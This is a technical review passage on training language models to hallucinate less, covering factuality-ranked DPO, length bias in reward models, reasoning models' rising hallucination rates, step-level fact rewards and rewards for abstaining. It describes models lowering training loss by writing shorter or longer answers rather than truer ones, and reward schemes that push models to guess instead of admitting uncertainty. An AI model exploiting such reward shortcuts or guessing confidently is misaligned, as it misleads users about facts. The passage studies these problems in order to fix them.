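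Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied the role of answer length in *A Long Way to Go*, training Llama 7B with PPO on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, the only one labeled by human annotators, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The figure was 27% for a dataset with machine-made labels and 53% for one based on upvotes. Longer answers were preferred only slightly more often in the data, but the reward model relied heavily on length. After it was trained on pairs balanced for length, its accuracy in predicting the WebGPT annotators' choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance.

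Whether a longer answer is better depends on what the added text contains. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often have good reason to prefer a fuller answer. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make Llama 2 70B better at following instructions, with the model's own ratings as labels. Its biographies grew by 22%, and the average biography gained 3.5 correct facts and 8.2 false ones. On everyday questions that called for facts, answers grew by 64% and their factual precision rose from 38.6% to 41.6%, but the number of false facts per answer also rose, from 29.0 to 34.6.

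### Pairs ranked by a fact check

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) built preference pairs without human raters. They sampled several answers to each prompt, used GPT-3.5 to split the answers into atomic claims, scored the claims, and averaged each answer's scores. They then compared every pair of answers to the same prompt, marked the one with the higher average as preferred, and dropped ties. They fine-tuned the model on all the sampled answers, then ran DPO on the pairs.

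A prompt with $n$ answers gives up to $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The training set had 296 well-known people with ten biographies each, for at most 13,320 pairs. A second set had 150 medical conditions, with six questions about each and six answers per question, for at most 13,500 pairs. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography for human checking. At that price, checking the 2,960 biographies alone would have cost nearly $12,000.

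Tian and colleagues tried two ways of scoring a claim. The first, FActScore, used a small fine-tuned model to judge whether Wikipedia supports the claim. The second needed no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, a language model answered it 20 times, and a program grouped matching answers. The score was the share of answers in the largest group.

The reference-free score can rate a false claim highly because it measures how consistently the model answers a question about the claim, not whether the claim matches those answers. Suppose a biography calls the cellist Yo-Yo Ma a flutist. The method turns this claim into the question "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and 19 of the 20 sampled answers might be "the cello". The false claim then scores 0.95. The score can therefore penalize claims on subjects where the model is unsure, but it misses errors on subjects the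 model knows well.

The results below are for Llama 2 7B, on prompts about 59 people and 50 medical conditions held out of training. Meta trained the chat version with RLHF on human preferences.

| Model | Biographies: correct / false claims | Precision | Medical answers: correct / false claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
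| DPO, reference-free score | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |
| DPO, Wikipedia score | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |

Compared with the chat model, DPO with the Wikipedia score lowered the share of false claims by 58% on biographies and by 40% on medical questions. It also produced more correct claims than the SFT model, so its precision did not come from saying less. The reference-free score was less reliable. When it was used to train the older Llama 1 7B, correct claims per biography fell from 13.8 to 10.6, and false claims in medical answers rose slightly, from 6.3 to 6.9.

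Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to rank the training answers and to grade the results, so the model might have learned to score well without becoming more accurate. To test this, they paid people to check a sample of Llama 1's answers. By the human count, accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. FActScore overstated the medical gain, showing 27 points where the human count showed 18, but most of the improvement was real.

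Tuning also changed the style of the models' output. GPT-4 rated the tuned Llama 1 model less conversational than its SFT version in 31 of 40 cases, and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order. Applying DPO with the Wikipedia score to the chat model, which already followed instructions well, raised biography precision by only about 8 points, to 83.1%.

### Accurate text that makes a model less accurate

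An easier way to get factual answers is to let the model consult a search system while it writes. Lin and colleagues tested this on biographies with Llama 2 7B, using 500 people for training and 183 for testing. The model was far more accurate with the search system, but training it on the answers it wrote that way made it less accurate.

| Model | FActScore | Correct / false facts |
|---|---|---|
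| Untuned | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Untuned, with a retriever | 55.4 | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT on retriever-assisted answers | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO on its own answers, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO, retriever-assisted answers preferred to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

Lin and colleagues give an explanation close to Schulman's, that the retrieved text contains facts the model does not know. The difference is small for SFT, about 2 points, but much larger for DPO, and the way they built the pairs may have contributed. Every preferred answer came from the model with the retriever and every rejected one from the model without it. The model can therefore lower the DPO loss by imitating anything that distinguishes the preferred answers, such as denser detail, but without the retriever it has to invent that detail. This shortcut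 is not available when both answers come from the same model under the same conditions.

Fine-tuning on human-written answers similarly reduced factual accuracy. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions with human answers from the public Open Assistant collection. The tuned model's FActScore on biographies was 44.7, compared with 53.1 for the untuned model when shown five sample biographies. Correct facts rose from 15.3 to 21.1 per biography, while false ones doubled from 13.5 to 26.8. SFT on the model's own answers gave 19.6 correct and 20.6 false facts. About half the increase in false facts thus occurred without any human text, so unfamiliar facts cannot fully explain it. On FAVA, a third test set, the model trained on human answers was slightly more accurate than the one trained on its own answers.

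The full FLAME method combines these lessons. The model first sorts instructions into those that call for facts, such as a history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a story about a pig on the moon. SFT then trains on the pre-trained model's own answers for factual instructions and on human answers for the others. DPO uses ordinary preference pairs for instruction following, plus factuality pairs for the factual instructions. Each factuality pair consists of the best and worst of several answers, which a checker with a retriever scores by their share of correct facts.

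On biographies, standard SFT and DPO gave a FActScore of 42.3. Changing the SFT targets raised it to 46.3, and adding the factuality pairs raised it to 47.9. On everyday factual questions, the corresponding scores were 41.6, 43.9 and 48.7. Most of the gain on biographies came from changing the SFT targets, while most of the gain on everyday questions came from the factuality pairs. Even the full method left the model less accurate on biographies than it had been before any tuning.

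FLAME did at least keep the model helpful. An automatic judge preferred its answers to the standard model's 51.2% of the time. Lin and colleagues also tried using factuality pairs alone, which they consider similar to the method of Tian and colleagues, and the judge preferred the resulting answers to the standard model's 40.8% of the time.

### The model as its own grader

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, also label answers without reference texts, but they ask the model about each claim directly. GPT-3.5 again splits the answer into claims and writes a question for each. They then give the model the question, with the claim as a proposed answer, and ask it to choose between "True" and "False". The probability it gives to "True" is the claim's score. This avoids the Yo-Yo Ma problem, because a model that has learned that he plays the cello can reject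 "flute". Finally, they use DPO to train the model to prefer the highest-scoring answers over the rest.

Without further training, the models were overconfident graders, so Zhang and colleagues trained the grader on questions with known answers, about 50,000 from Wikipedia and 32,500 from a collection of multiple-choice tasks. They sampled the model's answers, compared them with the correct ones, and taught the grader to label each as true or false. The method doesn't require fact-checking the biographies themselves, but its labels depend on the grader's training with known answers as well as the model's own judgment.

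With the trained grader, Llama 2 7B's FActScore on biographies rose from 40.5 to 46.5. The biographies also got longer, and the number of false facts per biography rose from 12.7 to 14.4. With the untrained grader, the score was 42.7, the same as with the reference-free method of Tian and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues caution that they used far fewer training prompts than Tian's team, which may have put Tian's method at a disadvantage.

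A model can only reject a claim if something it has learned counts against that claim. On common-sense questions, the trained grader scored a correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 85% of the time. On medical exam questions it did so 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Self-grading is therefore weakest in the subjects the model has learned least about, where its answers are also most likely to be wrong.

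### When "truer" becomes "shorter"

Deleting false claims makes an answer more accurate and shorter. If the preferred answers in a dataset are mostly the shorter ones, DPO can lower its loss by training the model to write shorter answers.

Suppose a model writes two biographies of the same person. The longer one makes twenty claims in 300 words. Fourteen are true, and the last four are false. The shorter one is the same text without those four claims, so it makes sixteen claims in 240 words, fourteen of them true. Precision is 70% for the longer biography and 87.5% for the shorter, so the shorter one is the preferred response under the fact check.

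Training could fit this pair by making the four false claims less likely, or simply by making the model more likely to stop after 240 words. Say that only the stopping changes, and that the probability of ending at that point goes from 10% to 20%. The probability of carrying on falls from 90% to 80%. The log-ratio of the shorter answer rises from 0 to $\log 2 = 0.69$, and that of the longer answer falls to $\log(0.8/0.9) = -0.12$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss becomes

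$$-\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times [0.69 - (-0.12)]\big) = 0.653$$

The loss has fallen from 0.693 at the start of training, although the model is no better at telling true claims from false ones. On another subject, the same model might have written fourteen true and six false claims before training, evenly mixed. If it now stops halfway, it writes seven true and three false claims. This halves the number of false claims, but it also halves the number of true ones, so precision is still 70%.

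Chen, Kulikov and colleagues guard against this by matching lengths. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and picked the pair with the largest gap in precision, provided that the gap was above 0.1 and that the lengths $\ell$ of the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ satisfied

$$\left|\,1 - \frac{\ell(y_w)}{\ell(y_l)}\,\right| \le 0.1$$

The pair of biographies above would fail, since 240/300 is 0.8. Because there were ten answers to choose from, about 4,000 prompts still gave 3,700 pairs after filtering. Chen, Asai and colleagues apply almost the same rule to pairs drawn from eight answers. FLAME instead discards a factuality pair if the two answers' ratings for instruction following differ by more than 0.5 on a five-point scale.

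Even when the two answers in each pair are matched for length, the preferred one can still be a few percent shorter in most pairs, make fewer claims in the same number of words, or be less relevant. The length-matched DPO model of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues gave more correct facts than its starting model, but an automatic judge preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time.

It is less clear how often DPO shortens answers in practice. When Lin and colleagues trained on factuality pairs alone, with no length filter, biographies were about 4% shorter than after SFT, but answers on the other two test sets were more than 20% longer. Tian and colleagues also used no length filter, and their Llama 2 model trained with the Wikipedia score made more claims per biography than the SFT model (about 19 versus 17) but fewer per medical answer (16 versus 18.5).

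### Costs, limits and newer variants

DPO's main practical advantage is that it separates checking from training. A developer can use a slow fact checker, inspect the pairs, remove bad ones, and then train on a fixed dataset without running a verifier. Tian and colleagues chose DPO partly because PPO is complex to implement and tune. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) still gives simplicity and efficiency as reasons to prefer DPO to reinforcement learning.

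Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran DPO on 16 H100 graphics processors and online training on 72: 32 to update the model, 8 to sample answers and 32 to check them. These counts leave out how long each run took and the checking done before DPO. DPO required checking more answers than one pass of online training, but those checks do not have to be fast. Ten answers to each of 4,000 prompts make 40,000 answers to check for DPO, while four answers per prompt make 16,000 for one pass of online training.

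A preference pair is also a crude label for a long answer. The preferred answer usually contains some false claims, which DPO makes more likely along with the true ones, and the rejected answer contains true claims that DPO makes less likely. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by labeling each sentence, so that the model learns only from the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences in the rejected one. Sentence labels need to be accurate, however. Lin and colleagues tried to improve their factuality score by skipping sentences that needed no checking, such as "Of course." Their classifier made so many mistakes that FActScore on biographies fell from 45.0 to 42.9.

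Other recent work changes where the labels come from. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) adds a yes-or-no factuality label to ordinary preference data to correct for cases where the preference conflicts with the facts. This is simpler than scoring every claim, and it addresses the raters' bias directly. The 2026 summarization paper combines several automatic metrics so that its preference pairs do not depend on a single checker's errors.

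Preference tuning trains the model only on answers it has sampled, however accurate the labels are. If all ten answers to a question are mostly false, the least false one still becomes the preferred answer. If none of the ten is "I don't know", the model can't learn to decline from the resulting pairs. Goldberg noted the same limit in reinforcement learning. Errors that first appear during training are also missing from the pairs unless the developer samples new answers.

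## Why reasoning models hallucinated more, and rewards for reasoning steps

Unlike preference tuning, online reinforcement learning doesn't depend on a fixed set of answers. Its first large-scale use after RLHF was to build reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before giving a final answer. This training had little to do with hallucination, and much of the reward depended only on whether the final answer to a mathematics or programming problem was correct. In 2025, several groups reported that such models hallucinated more than earlier ones.

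### Hallucination rates of commercial models

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (April 2025), which reports tests done before release, compares them with o1, an earlier reasoning model. The models answered short questions from memory, about public figures in PersonQA and obscure facts in SimpleQA.

| Model | PersonQA: correct / hallucinated | SimpleQA: correct / hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
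| o1 | 47% / 16% | 47% / 44% |
| o3 | 59% / 33% | 49% / 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% / 48% | 20% / 79% |

According to the card, o3 makes more claims, so it makes more correct ones and more false ones. The numbers partly support this. If both PersonQA figures are shares of all questions, o1 declined 37% of them and o3 only 8%. But o3 was also wrong more often when it answered (36% of attempts, against 25% for o1). Some of that increase is expected, because the questions o1 declined were presumably harder. Results for o4-mini are worse still, but it is a smaller model and has stored fewer facts.

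All three models went through reinforcement learning, so the table can't show its effect. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues made a more relevant comparison, between reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on long answers. The hallucination rate was 10 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for its counterpart, and 13 points higher for QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team. Even these pairs differ in more than reinforcement learning, since DeepSeek also fine-tuned R1 on worked solutions.

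OpenAI has reported lower hallucination rates since then. According to its GPT-5 system card (August 2025), the share of false claims from the reasoning version of GPT-5 was 65% smaller than o3's on typical ChatGPT prompts with web search. In SimpleQA results that OpenAI published in September 2025, a small version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 26% of the questions wrongly and declined 52%, while o4-mini answered 75% wrongly and declined 1%. Accuracy was about the same, at 22% and 24%, so nearly all of the improvement came from declining to answer more often. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported that the model gave 30% fewer responses with errors than GPT-5.1. When it launched GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it reported that the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, on prompts where users had flagged errors. These percentages come from different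 sets of prompts, so multiplying them would not give the total improvement.

OpenAI has not disclosed the training data or the rewards behind these models, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning caused a fall in hallucination from one model to the next, or the rise from o1 to o3. To find out, we need experiments that train the same model in different ways.

### Lost refusals

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They then gave the models unanswerable problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. All four models refused less often after the training than before it. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%.

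In one example, someone has written consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erased one, and the problem gives the average of the rest. In the original version, the integers are stated to start at 1, and the altered version leaves this out. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues tried to restore the refusals by replacing some of the training problems with unanswerable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by deleting a condition in a real problem or making it vague, such as changing "the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" to "the set of some positive integers". Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 and judged 87% of the changes successful. A response earned a reward of 1 if it correctly answered an answerable problem or said "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The table compares ordinary training with training in which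 10% of the problems were unanswerable. SelfAware consists of factual questions that have no answer, such as where all the aliens are, and the last two columns show results on ordinary mathematics tests.

| Model | Refusals, UMWP | Refusals, SelfAware | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
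| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Replacing 1% of the problems had little effect, and the smallest model needed 30%. With 50% replaced, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems dropped from about 55% to 45%.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. The SelfAware result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the test used only unanswerable questions from that set. A model that declined every factual question would score 100%, and Shi and colleagues report no test on answerable ones. Incomplete mathematics problems are also a special case, because the model can tell from the text that something is missing. The text of an ordinary trivia question doesn't show whether the model has learned the answer.

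In ordinary training every problem has an answer, so refusals are never rewarded. When the experiment rewarded them on a tenth of the problems, refusals returned in three of the four models.

### Li and Ng's comparisons

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that the training process itself makes reasoning models hallucinate more. They compared six ordinary models with six reasoning models on three tests and found more hallucination in the reasoning models. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese, and HaluEval-QA gives a question with two candidate answers and asks which is correct. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 on all three, with 45.2% against 53.0% on TruthfulQA, 51.1% against 59.1% on HalluQA, and 51.8% against 70.6% on HaluEval-QA.

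Only two of the six pairs, those with DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, provide evidence about reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made the other four reasoning models by distillation, that is, by supervised fine-tuning of smaller models on 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning written by R1. These distilled models have some of the worst scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave truthful answers to 26.4% of the TruthfulQA questions, and its distilled counterpart to 8.8%. Because the distillation used no reinforcement learning, this drop fits Schulman's warning about training a small model on a larger model's answers better than it fits Li and Ng's account. Li and Ng's results also include a counterexample. OpenAI's o1 scored higher than the non-reasoning GPT-4o on all three tests, although the two are not a matched pair.

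The HaluEval-QA scores are also suspiciously low. Guessing between two answers should give about 50%, but the distilled 7B model scored 11.6% and even the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 38.4%. A model would need to know many of the right answers to pick the wrong ones so consistently. More likely, many outputs contained no usable choice, and the test counted them as hallucinations.

Li and Ng also read 200 HaluEval-QA outputs on questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not. Most of R1's errors came from a mistake in the intermediate reasoning. In the next largest group, the reasoning was right but the final answer contradicted it. In others, R1 reached the right answer, then kept reasoning and changed it to a wrong one. They didn't examine the opposite cases, where R1 was right and V3 wrong, so the sample can't show whether long reasoning does more harm than good.

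### Three proposed causes

Li and Ng offer a three-part mathematical explanation. They assume a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

Their first cause is high-variance gradients. A gradient is the direction and size of a training update. Suppose the model produces a correct answer $y^*$ with probability $p$, and let $v$ be the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, the update that makes this answer more likely. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update is $v$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise, so

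$$\text{mean} = p\,v, \qquad \text{variance} = p(1-p)\,\|v\|^2$$

Li and Ng's formula gives a low variance when $p$ is small, although they describe it as extremely high. It is high only relative to the squared mean, by a factor of $(1-p)/p$, which is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and 99 at $p = 0.01$. Training on very hard questions is therefore erratic, with long stretches without updates and an occasional jump. But erratic updates aren't biased towards false answers, so this explains slow learning better than it explains hallucination.

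The second is entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different answers. Li and Ng argue that a model must keep trying many answers to find the rare correct one, and that it will often produce false ones as a result. However, their proof assumes rather than shows that every untried answer keeps some minimum probability, and nothing in the reward enforces this.

The third proposed cause is "spurious local optima". If a model always gives the same wrong answer, every sample earns 0, the gradient is zero, and training never corrects the error. This is true, and the same problem occurs in GRPO when every answer in a group is wrong. It explains why an existing error survives training but not why training would create new ones. It also applies to a model that always says "I don't know", which earns 0 every time and so has no gradient.

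Unlike this simple algorithm, GRPO lowers the probability of wrong answers whenever the group contains a correct one. As in the telephone example, it then also lowers the probability of "I don't know."

That suggests a simpler cause, which is that the reward never gives credit for abstaining. Li and Ng's experiments can't distinguish this cause from the three they propose. They tracked accuracy, response length and factuality during training, but not gradient variance or entropy. They also never varied the reward for abstaining or reported how often the models declined to answer. TruthfulQA normally counts a refusal as truthful, so part of R1's lower score there could come from refusing less often. On HaluEval-QA the model must choose one of two answers, so refusing less often is a poor explanation for R1's 19-point drop.

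*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did vary the reward when training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions. The model's average hallucination rate rose from 53.1% to 63.3% with a right/wrong reward, but fell to 20.5% when abstaining scored between a right and a wrong answer. Both runs used GRPO, so they had the same noisy updates and need to explore. With the right/wrong reward, accuracy also rose from 32.1% to 36.7% and abstention disappeared, so reporting accuracy alone would have made the result look like an improvement.

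The choice of training questions matters too. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct using GRPO with a reward for format and correct answers. After training on 8,523 mathematics problems, the model's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA fell from 30.4% to 18.1%. After training on the same problems plus 2,000 factual questions, it rose to 42.6%. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the share fell from 22.9% to 14.2% with mathematics alone and rose to 35.6% with the factual questions added. Li and Ng's three causes should have been present in both runs, and neither run rewarded abstention, so none of these explanations predicts the reversal. Mathematics training may have changed how the models answer ordinary questions, or even their answer format, since the mathematics-only models also scored about 10% on HaluEval-QA, a two-way choice where random guessing would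 score about 50%.

The experiments support the claims that training only on mathematics can make a model worse on factual questions, and that a right/wrong reward removes abstentions even when the training questions are factual. They don't support the broader claim that reinforcement learning on final answers raises hallucination.

### Checking each step

A right/wrong reward has another weakness, which paying for abstention doesn't fix. A model can reach the correct answer through false statements, and the reward then reinforces all of them. Li and Ng's method, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), therefore checks the reasoning as well. Each factual training question comes with passages from Wikipedia. A small checking model compares every sentence $z_j$ of the reasoning with the passages and gives it a score $f(z_j)$ of 1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and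 0 if they do neither. The reward for a whole output with $N$ sentences is

$$R(y) = R_{\text{answer}}(y) + \frac{f(z_1) + \dots + f(z_N)}{N}$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This already gives training something to work with when all the final answers in a group are wrong, because some of them will contain more supported sentences than others.

FSPO also adjusts the advantage sentence by sentence. GRPO normally gives every token in an output the same advantage $A$. FSPO reverses the sign of $A$ for a contradicted sentence in an above-average output, so training makes that sentence less likely and the rest of the output more likely. It also reverses the sign for a supported sentence in a below-average output, so that sentence becomes more likely.

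Li and Ng used FSPO to train three models on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems. Compared with the same models before FSPO training, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 26.4% to 41.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The relevant control is GRPO on the same questions with a reward for the answer only. Li and Ng ran this control for Qwen2.5-7B on HaluEval-QA and one mathematics test, and FSPO scored higher on both.

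FARCA addresses two weaknesses in this scheme. One sentence can contain both a true and a false claim, and the checking model can be wrong. Xie and colleagues use GPT-4o to split the reasoning into atomic facts and trace each one back to the tokens that express it. The checker gives each fact a support score between 0 and 1, which they rescale to a value $r$ between −1 and 1. They then remove the most relevant sentence from the evidence and run the check again. If the score hardly changes, the verdict probably never depended on the evidence, so it gets a low weight $w$. The tokens of that fact receive the advantage

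$$\bar{A} = (1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|$$

Suppose an output has an advantage of 1 and contains a claim that the checker scores at 0.1, which makes $r = -0.8$. If removing the key sentence raises the score to 0.4, the weight is 0.90 under FARCA's settings and the claim's advantage becomes −0.62, so training makes the claim less likely. If removing the sentence raises the score only to 0.12, the weight is 0.35 and the claim's advantage stays positive, at 0.36.

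Xie and colleagues compared FARCA with plain GRPO and their own re-runs of earlier methods on the same mix of factual and mathematics questions. The results below are for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. KnowRL also rewards factual reasoning, and MATH-500 is a mathematics test.

| Training | TruthfulQA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 16.4 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, no reward for steps | 42.6 | 22.7 | 53.2 |
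| FSPO | 35.5 | 19.3 | 36.2 |
| KnowRL | 42.0 | 20.7 | 51.8 |
| FARCA | 45.4 | 25.8 | 63.2 |

FARCA beat plain GRPO by about 3 points on each of the two hallucination tests, a modest gain next to the 24.5 points on TruthfulQA from adding factual questions to the mathematics. The mathematics results raise doubts about the comparison. FARCA gained 10 points on MATH-500, even though its fact checks applied only to the factual questions. FSPO barely improved on the untrained model on that test, although Li and Ng had reported large gains in mathematics. The FSPO re-run may have gone badly.

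### Consistency as a substitute for evidence

These checks need a reference text for every question. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning models often misstate facts they know, and propose a method that needs no reference text. They sampled 2,500 problems, had a larger model find the first faulty step in each failed solution, and turned the false statement into a separate question. If the original model then answered correctly, they counted the error as caused by context.

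Of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's solutions, 66.3% were correct, 22.8% contained an error caused by context, 7.1% contradicted their own earlier text and 3.8% failed for lack of knowledge. Errors caused by context therefore made up about two thirds of the failures. Hu, Tong and colleagues found similar errors, in which models confused two scientists despite knowing the facts that distinguish them. But the problems given to Qwen3 came from a mathematics collection, where obscure facts seldom matter, so the small share of failures from lack of knowledge is weak evidence about biographies or trivia.

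If the model knows a fact but gets it wrong in one solution, its other solutions to the same problem will probably get it right. GRPO already samples several solutions, so Hu and colleagues ask the model whether each of the others supports or contradicts a given step. Solutions with a correct final answer count four times as much as those with a wrong one. Steps that agree with the other solutions then get a slightly higher advantage than steps that don't. A consistency score one standard deviation above the solution's average changes a step's advantage by 5%, and the change is capped at 20%.

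The method beat plain GRPO on all three hallucination tests with all three models, by 0.6 to 2.6 points, but training took about 40% longer. Hu and colleagues ran every evaluation twice, but they don't report repeated training runs, so it's hard to know how much of a one-point gain is chance. Like the reference-free score of Tian and colleagues, the method can't detect a mistake that the model makes in every solution, because the solutions still agree with each other.

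Hu and colleagues also re-ran FSPO, which did better than in FARCA's comparison. It beat plain GRPO in six of the nine cases, but was 5.4 points worse on TruthfulQA with Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

### How much the step reward adds

KnowRL gives the clearest view of what a reward for steps contributes, because its developers removed the parts of the reward one at a time. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, add up three scores:

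- 1 for the required output format, or −1 if the format is wrong
- 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer
- the share of atomic facts in the reasoning that a knowledge base supports, between 0 and 1

Ignoring the fact score, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct earns $3p - 1$ on average, so answering earns more than refusing only if $p$ is above two thirds. Ren and colleagues trained a distilled 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on 300 questions from SimpleQA and 300 from a Chinese counterpart.

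| Reward | SimpleQA: wrong / declined / correct | Chinese SimpleQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 78.0% / 20.3% / 1.7% | 68.3% |
| Format and facts | 80.7% / 17.3% / 2.0% | 75.3% |
| Format and answer | 60.7% / 37.3% / 2.0% | 41.0% |
| All three | 57.7% / 40.7% / 1.7% | 58.3% |
| All three, refusals scored −1 | 78.7% / 20.3% / 1.0% | 84.3% |

The full reward cut wrong answers on SimpleQA by 20 percentage points, and refusals rose by the same amount. The model answered five of the 300 questions correctly both before and after training. The fact score alone did not reduce wrong answers. Adding it to the answer score lowered the SimpleQA error rate by 3 points, or nine questions, which could be due to chance. On the Chinese questions, the error rate was 17 points higher with the fact score than without it.

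Scoring refusals at −1 eliminated the benefit on SimpleQA, even though the fact checks remained in place. In a separate run with that penalty, refusals rose at first, apparently because wrong answers were penalized, and then fell as the model learned that a guess could never score worse than a refusal. In Ren and colleagues' own results, nearly all of KnowRL's benefit comes from rewarding refusals, although they present it as a method that teaches a model its limits by checking its reasoning.

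Wei and colleagues tested a reward for reasoning in a setting where abstaining already scored better than a wrong answer. On CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents available, their simple three-way reward gave a hallucination rate of 19.4% and an accuracy of 56.6%. Adding a reward for reasoning quality left the hallucination rate at about 19% and did not raise their truthfulness score, which is accuracy minus hallucination rate. Unlike FARCA, the added reward assessed the reasoning in general and did not check each fact against evidence, so checks on individual facts might still help. FARCA and the consistency method both improved on plain GRPO, but neither comparison included a model rewarded for saying "I don't know".

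## Rewards for admitting uncertainty

If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both receive zero reward, guessing never lowers a model's reward. Researchers have changed this by giving abstentions a higher reward than wrong answers, or by having the model state how likely its answer is to be right and rewarding accurate estimates.

### Why right/wrong grading favors guessing

Suppose a test asks for a stranger's birthday and gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a random date earns 1/365 of a point on average. Over 365 such questions, a model that guesses gets about one right and 364 wrong, and it ranks above a model that declines them all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that abstaining is never the best response under right/wrong grading, whatever the test-taker believes about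 the answer, because at least one answer must have some chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, and its rubric may score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains a hallucination. The researchers argue that developers tune models to do well on such tests, and that adding a few tests for hallucination won't change much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

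The paper also explains why models have so much to guess about. Even if every sentence in the pre-training text were true, some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely for a model to learn them. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting error rate:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{valid}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's outputs that contain an error. $\text{err}_{\text{valid}}$ is the error rate when the model's probabilities are used to sort an even mix of valid and erroneous statements. $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. $\delta$ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and pre-training tends to make it small. For facts the model could not have learned, sorting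 is close to a coin toss, so $\text{err}_{\text{valid}}$ approaches 0.5 and the bound approaches 1. In a related result, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

Kalai and Vempala (2023) had proved an earlier version, without prompts or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. "Calibrated" here refers to how well the model's probabilities match its training text, not to its stated confidence, so the result does not mean that a model trained to report its confidence accurately must hallucinate. The bound also doesn't make hallucination inevitable after further training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a table of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate.

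Their argument about grading proves that an incentive exists, but it doesn't show that developers follow it. OpenAI's results suggest that they sometimes don't, since gpt-5-thinking-mini declines to answer far more SimpleQA questions than o4-mini and is only slightly less accurate. The incentive is far more direct when the right/wrong score is itself the training reward. The prediction holds up well in that case, as the vanishing abstentions in experiments by Wei and colleagues showed.

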